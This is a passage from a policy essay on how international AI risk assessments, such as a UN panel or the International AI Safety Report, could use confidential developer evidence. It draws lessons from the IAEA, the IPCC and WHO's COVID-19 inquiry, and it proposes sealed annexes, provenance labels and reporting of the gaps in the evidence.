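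The EU is now studying how to add cooperative access. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office asks for proposals on embedded evaluators, such as the METR team now at Anthropic. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on what these evaluators may publish, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state how redactions affect its conclusions. The call does not commit the AI Office to any rule.

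EU guidance could help an international assessor more than another confidential channel would if it led evaluators to list the access a company refused and to explain each redaction. An assessor in any country could read the list and the explanations without a security clearance or an agreement with the EU.

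## The cases compared, and the design choices they bear on

Government channels are the last of the eight cases. The cases differ in who can check the evidence and in what readers learn about the parts they cannot see.

| Case | Who holds the evidence | Who can check it | Who can block publication | What the public sees | How gaps are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly developers | Anyone, but only as far as the companies' own documents | Nobody outside the team; the chair decides | The report and its references | General warnings, no record of requests |
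| UN scientific panel on AI | Developers and governments | Anyone, for published sources | Nobody outside the panel | Reports and references | A list of open questions that omits withheld tests |
| IPCC | Mostly researchers | Anyone; reviewers can request unpublished sources | Governments, for the summary | Reports, drafts, comments and replies | Ratings of evidence, agreement and confidence |
| Glyphosate and Tamiflu | Manufacturers | Regulators, and later outsiders | Manufacturers, until courts, new law or pressure opened the files | In the EU, studies with marked deletions | The EU compares applications with a list of notified studies |
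| CFC production | Producers | Nobody checked the returns; air samples tested the totals | Producers, for their own figures | Industry totals | An estimate of the share of output covered |
| Origin of COVID-19 | Chinese institutions and US agencies | Only the holders, for the withheld records | The governments that hold the records | WHO's report and declassified summaries | WHO's advisers list requests and refusals |
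| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four developers | METR | Companies, for unpublished facts about themselves | A report with some unmarked cuts | A redaction statement, but no record of exits |
| EU, California and UK channels | Developers, then public bodies | The public body that receives it | The developer or the law, depending on the channel | Summaries and anonymised results | Little or nothing by right |

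Good access to evidence did not guarantee good reporting of the gaps in it. WHO's advisers on COVID-19 saw far less of the evidence they needed than METR did, but they told readers more about what was missing.

### Public sources only, or confidential evidence under conditions

Admitting only public sources, as the International AI Safety Report does in practice, keeps developers out of the editing. But *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) noted that the report series had no mechanism for classified or proprietary data, although much of the newest evidence on AI is proprietary.

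Whether a source is public is also a poor guide to whether anyone can check it. The ghostwritten review of glyphosate sat in a journal for 25 years, while Roche's private trial reports contained the detail that Cochrane's reviewers needed. The WHO's cancer agency excluded published tables that were too thin for an independent assessment. An AI body could apply the same standard to confidential files and admit a result only if:

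- its readers get the full record, including the test plan, the transcripts and any abandoned runs
- the developer lists every test of that kind on the same version of the model
- both sides agree on publication rights before anyone opens the file
- the public report identifies each finding that relies on the file

If a company offers only a table of scores, the body can still cite the table as the company's statement.

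These conditions take time to negotiate, so it makes sense to reserve them for questions where confidential data could change the answer. Economists can study jobs and prices with public data, but only a developer can show how its unreleased model behaved in a dangerous-capability test.

### Who should keep the files

A **national institute**, such as the UK AI Security Institute, already has technical staff and relationships with developers. However, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, and concludes that they would probably have to recognise one another's results. An international body would then receive an American institute's conclusions about an American model, but would have no right to see the underlying data.

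A trusted third party handled the CFC producers' confidential data. Pouget and colleagues propose similar intermediaries for AI, which could filter, aggregate and anonymise company data before publishing them. But if an intermediary filters the data first, the assessors depend on its choices about what to share as well as the developer's.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts at which participants wanted an intermediary outside both government and industry. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. NASA is a government agency, so the example supports separation from the regulator more than separation from government. Also, because there are many airlines, an anonymous aviation report need not identify one, whereas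 a report about an advanced AI model would often identify its developer.

An **international secretariat**, which belongs to no single country, can publish conclusions while keeping the data behind them secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does.

#### How the IAEA words its conclusions

Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts it to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field. It publishes its conclusions in an annual Safeguards Statement, without the inspection files.

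The strength of a conclusion depends on the inspectors' access. Under a basic agreement, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Countries that also accept an Additional Protocol give inspectors more information and wider access, and the IAEA can then reach a "broader conclusion" that also covers undeclared material. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation in a 2026 statement.

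Some countries with little nuclear material have older agreements that restrict inspections. In 2025 the IAEA wrote that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for these countries, which is not an accusation of cheating. An AI body could similarly match its wording to the evidence it had. It could use its strongest wording for models it had tested itself, use weaker wording where it had only read records, and draw no conclusion where a developer had offered only a summary.

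#### When Iran closed the door

After Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors lost access to every safeguarded facility except the Bushehr power plant, according to the EEAS (2025). That November, the agency could visit some sites the strikes had not hit, but it described verification of the enriched uranium as "long overdue" (quoted in CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*). In February 2026, it reported that it "cannot verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment-related activities" (quoted in Newsday).

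By November 2026 the wording was starker. The agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency thereby withdrew its assurance that Iran had not diverted uranium, without accusing it of doing so. It still reports the last known stock, 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but makes clear that it has lost track of it.

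The IAEA also keeps a dated record of the correspondence, which WHO's report on COVID-19 mostly lacked. The IAEA (2026) reports that on 2 February Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that four days later the agency asked to examine an enrichment plant.

The agency's reporting has weaknesses too. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American think tank, complained that an agency report that spring gave much less detail about the uranium's location than the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. The head of an AI body should not tell journalists more than the body's written report contains.

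The nuclear comparison gives only limited grounds for hope, because an AI body without a treaty would have less leverage than the International Atomic Energy Agency has over Iran. A treaty obliges Iran to admit inspectors, and the agency's board referred the country to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Two months later, the inspectors were still shut out of all but one site.

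#### Reading the files where they are

The files do not have to be sent to the body that examines them. Under US rules, the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, can grant a request not to physically send sensitive information to the IAEA. The NRC then chooses a place where the IAEA can examine it. The rules also treat keeping information from the public and sending it to the IAEA as separate decisions.

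This arrangement suits the UN panel on AI best, because a developer would worry less about a reading room on its own premises than about a copy held in New York. The panel's secretariat would keep only the register of requests and the readers' signed answers. The developer could still lock the room or change the files, so a national institute should hold a sealed copy where the law allows.

### A small group of cleared readers

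Someone has to read the confidential files, but giving all 40 members of the UN panel access would alarm any developer. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to give the most sensitive tests to public auditors with security clearance and leave routine ones to private firms. The EU's scientific panel already restricts confidential files to a small group.

One objection is that this creates two classes of member, probably divided by nationality. Developers would also want to exclude their rivals' employees. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies.

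A body can reduce the inequality by requiring security clearance only for files that a government has classified, and by opening purely commercial secrets to any member without ties to a competitor. The whole panel can also write the questions before the readers see the files, such as how many runs the developer made and whether the record supports the draft sentence. Each reader should answer separately and in writing. For the most important findings, two groups should read the same file, since two teams drew different conclusions from the Tamiflu trials.

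Members who have not read the file also need a way to withhold their support without resigning. The report could state, for instance, that five members read the records, 31 others endorsed the finding and four declined because they could not examine the evidence. If all the support for a finding is confidential, the panel should publish the finding as a statement by the named readers, so that the other members do not have to vouch for it.

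### Comments, vetoes and later release

A developer needs to see the draft before publication because an assessor may misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. METR gave companies a week, and a body that uses hazardous biology results might allow two. Without a deadline, a company could delay an unwelcome chapter until its model was obsolete. The body should accept comments only on factual errors, trade secrets and dangerous details, and if a developer doesn't reply by the deadline, treat that as consent.

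The developer should have no veto over conclusions. Anthropic had a veto over one of METR's reviews and let it appear uncut. But even an unused veto does harm, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked other reviews.

The difficult case is when the conclusion itself is confidential, for example that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of system. The body could then state the conclusion more generally, or delay publishing it while the developer warns the people at risk. If it delays publication, it should say so in the report and give an end date.

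Details that a company removes can go into a sealed annex, which the body releases once the reason for secrecy has gone. Three years might be a sensible default for trade secrets, and the company would have to justify any extension passage by passage. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon should stay sealed indefinitely.

#### A fingerprint for the sealed annex

Readers who finally see an annex will want to know that nobody has rewritten it in the meantime. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can prove this. A standard method called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The procedure is short:

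1. The assessors finish the annex and add a long random number to it.
2. They compute the fingerprint and print it in the public report.
3. The custodians lock away identical copies of the annex.
4. On release, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the printed one.

The random number prevents guessing. If an annex recorded only whether each of four developers had passed a test, it would have 16 possible versions. Without the random number, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of each version and see which one matched.

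If the body gave each part of the annex its own fingerprint and random number, it could release the commercial material while keeping the biology sealed. Developers could use the same method on their own test plans. If a company published a plan's fingerprint before running the tests, readers could later check whether the company had changed its definition of success.

A fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since publication; the contents may have been false or incomplete from the start. The fingerprint also can't restore a file the custodian has deleted, which is a good reason to have two custodians.

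### Labels, paired confidence and bounds

#### Provenance labels

Four labels would tell readers more than the International AI Safety Report's asterisk does:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can obtain the evidence and check it |
| Retested | An outsider ran the test, but the records are confidential |
| Inspected | Assessors read the developer's full record, but nobody repeated the test |
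| Stated | The developer reported the result, and assessors saw no full record |

A finding's label should reflect the weakest evidence essential to it. If a chapter cites nine open studies but its conclusion depends on one company's statement, the right label is "stated".

#### Confidence with and without the secret evidence

When a finding uses confidential evidence, the body can give two levels of confidence, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. If the two match, readers can ignore the confidential evidence. If confidence rises from low to high, readers know how much they are taking on trust. The US intelligence agencies' assurance about their classified annex on COVID-19 did not let readers make this comparison.

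The authors should agree on the public rating before anyone opens the confidential files, because people find it hard to disregard what they have read. Members outside the cleared group can then take full responsibility for that rating.

The pair of confidence ratings can also reveal confidential information. If confidence that safeguards fail jumps, readers can infer that the hidden results were bad, and because there are few developers, they may guess whose results they were. Companies should know this before they share their results.

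#### Bounds for missing answers

Suppose the body asks five developers whether they have a certain problem. Three reply, two of them have it, and the other two developers stay silent. It is tempting to report that two-thirds of developers have the problem, but this assumes that the silent ones resemble the rest. Bounds avoid the assumption:

lowest share = problems found ÷ all developers asked

highest share = (problems found + silent developers) ÷ all developers asked

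Provided that the three replies are correct, the share of the five developers with the problem is 40 per cent if neither silent developer has it, 60 per cent if one does, and 80 per cent if both do.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of developers who did not answer. Two missing answers would widen the range by only 2 percentage points if there were 100 developers, but by 40 points if there were five. The method also requires knowing the total number of developers, which readers of METR's pilot did not know because companies could leave without public notice.

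#### One finding under each rule

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules affect the assessment's text. An assessment body asks whether skilled testers could get past the safeguards of five developers' models within a day. Developer A has published a test in which testers did. B and C let the body's readers see their confidential records, which show that B's safeguards failed and C's held. D and E do not answer.

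| Rule | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|
| Public sources only | One developer has published a test in which its safeguards failed. We found no public results for the other four, so the share with this problem lies between 20% and 100%. |
| Confidential evidence admitted | Safeguards failed at two of the three developers whose results we have seen. |
| Provenance label | Safeguards failed at two of three developers. (Inspected: our readers saw two of the three records in confidence, and nobody has repeated those tests.) |
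| Paired confidence | More than one developer has this problem. Confidence is low on public evidence and high with the confidential records. |
| Bounds | Between 40% and 80% of the five developers have this problem. Two did not answer. |
| Access later lost | We last saw one developer's records in March, for a model it has since replaced. We are not able to conclude that its current safeguards hold. |

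The confidential records narrow the range from 80 percentage points to 40. They also show that the problem goes beyond developer A, which no public source could do. High confidence is reasonable here because a reader can see in a transcript that the testers succeeded.

But the wording "two of three" reveals a company's result. A's failure is public, so B and C each know that exactly one of them failed and can work out the other's result from their own. The bounds have the same flaw if the report names the developers who stayed silent. The body would need B's and C's consent to this disclosure before it read their files. If they refused, it could publish only that the problem affects more than one developer, though C could still infer B's result from that.

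The most useful parts for a minister are the range and the number of developers that gave no information. The label and the paired confidence can go in the chapter that the summary is based on.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

People were proposing a body like the IPCC for AI before either of the current assessments existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined a Commission on Frontier AI, in which governments would convene experts to establish a scientific position on risks and opportunities. Its co-authors included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

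Ho and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their own idea of a commission with broad political representation. They doubted it could build a consensus, because AI had a much thinner research base than climate science, and if governments nominated the experts, no established discipline would shield them from political pressure. They suggested that less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change, and the International AI Safety Report fits that suggestion well.

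Their main omission now seems to be access to evidence. They list access to models as a key challenge for a separate international research project, but not for the commission. A commission that reviewed only published work would have faced the same obstacle as the two current assessments.

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports in 2024. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on advanced AI, with a permanent host outside the UN. They rated three possible hosts. The network of AI safety institutes scored poorly on global inclusion, and the OECD scored well on competence. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored well on independence and inclusion, but its competence was uncertain.

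The UN General Assembly chose almost the opposite. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) reports that Costa Rica and Spain led the difficult negotiations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel for guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The result was a scientist-led annual report. Pouget and colleagues had warned that this model could dilute attention to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

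Two scientist-led series now cover overlapping subjects, and Bengio has led both. They could still divide the work as Pouget and colleagues wanted, with the UN panel taking the broad questions and leaving confidential evidence on the newest models to the smaller International AI Safety Report, which can change its procedures without a UN vote. But the Report still lacks a permanent host, and a developer will want to know who would be responsible for its files in five years.

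The 2026 workshop started from methods for estimating risk. Its participants liked the IPCC's use of many independently built models. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between AI risk models would justify more confidence, while disagreement would reveal which assumptions matter. This works only if the models have different inputs, because two teams that rely on the same developer's unpublished test would both reproduce any error in it.

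The workshop's most useful proposal for confidential evidence is tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the main insights and trusted technical bodies would also get detailed scenarios and numbers, depending on their legal mandate and security clearance. This is sensible within one country, but an international body would have to decide whose clearances to accept, and Jackson and colleagues do not settle that. They acknowledge that protecting such a body from commercial and political pressure while keeping participation broad is partly a problem of political design.

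### Capture, leaks, less testing and lost legitimacy

**Capture** is the hardest objection to answer, because assessors such as METR depend on developers' goodwill. Workshop participants wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they also serve, and Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Random assignment would at least stop a company from choosing a sympathetic evaluator. Marked redactions and written answers to fixed questions would make leniency easier to spot. None of this helps if assessors avoid an awkward question altogether, so people outside the cleared group should be able to propose questions.

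**Leaks** are likely if many governments receive the text. The IAEA's November 2026 report on Iran was restricted, but Bloomberg and AFP had seen it on the day it circulated. An AI body should assume that anything it sends to dozens of governments will become public, and should not send them the sealed annex. Individual readers may also become targets. When the United States offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran objected that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. For hazardous biology, it is safest if readers confirm a result on site and take no technical details away.

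Disclosure may also lead developers to do less testing, because a company cannot be asked for a result it does not have. The bounds partly remove this incentive, since a developer that never ran the test counts as unknown, just like one that refused to answer. But a company with a bad model may still prefer "unknown" to a recorded failure. Independent tests of released models would make it harder for such a company to keep its result unknown.

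Workshop participants also suggested safe-harbour rules, which would protect a developer that reports a danger before it has a fix. Only governments can grant this protection, and they should limit it to the report itself. Otherwise a company could escape liability for carelessness by reporting the danger early.

The assessment would **lose legitimacy** if it relied on secret evidence too often. A government whose experts cannot enter the reading room may fairly refuse to accept findings that come out of it. That government can check the rating based on public evidence, but this rating is of little use for findings that depend mostly on the secret files. The body could publish how many of its main findings changed rating because of confidential evidence. If two out of 30 changed, a sceptical government could still accept most of the report. If 20 did, the report would be closer to the private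 advice that Clark and colleagues distinguish from a scientific assessment.
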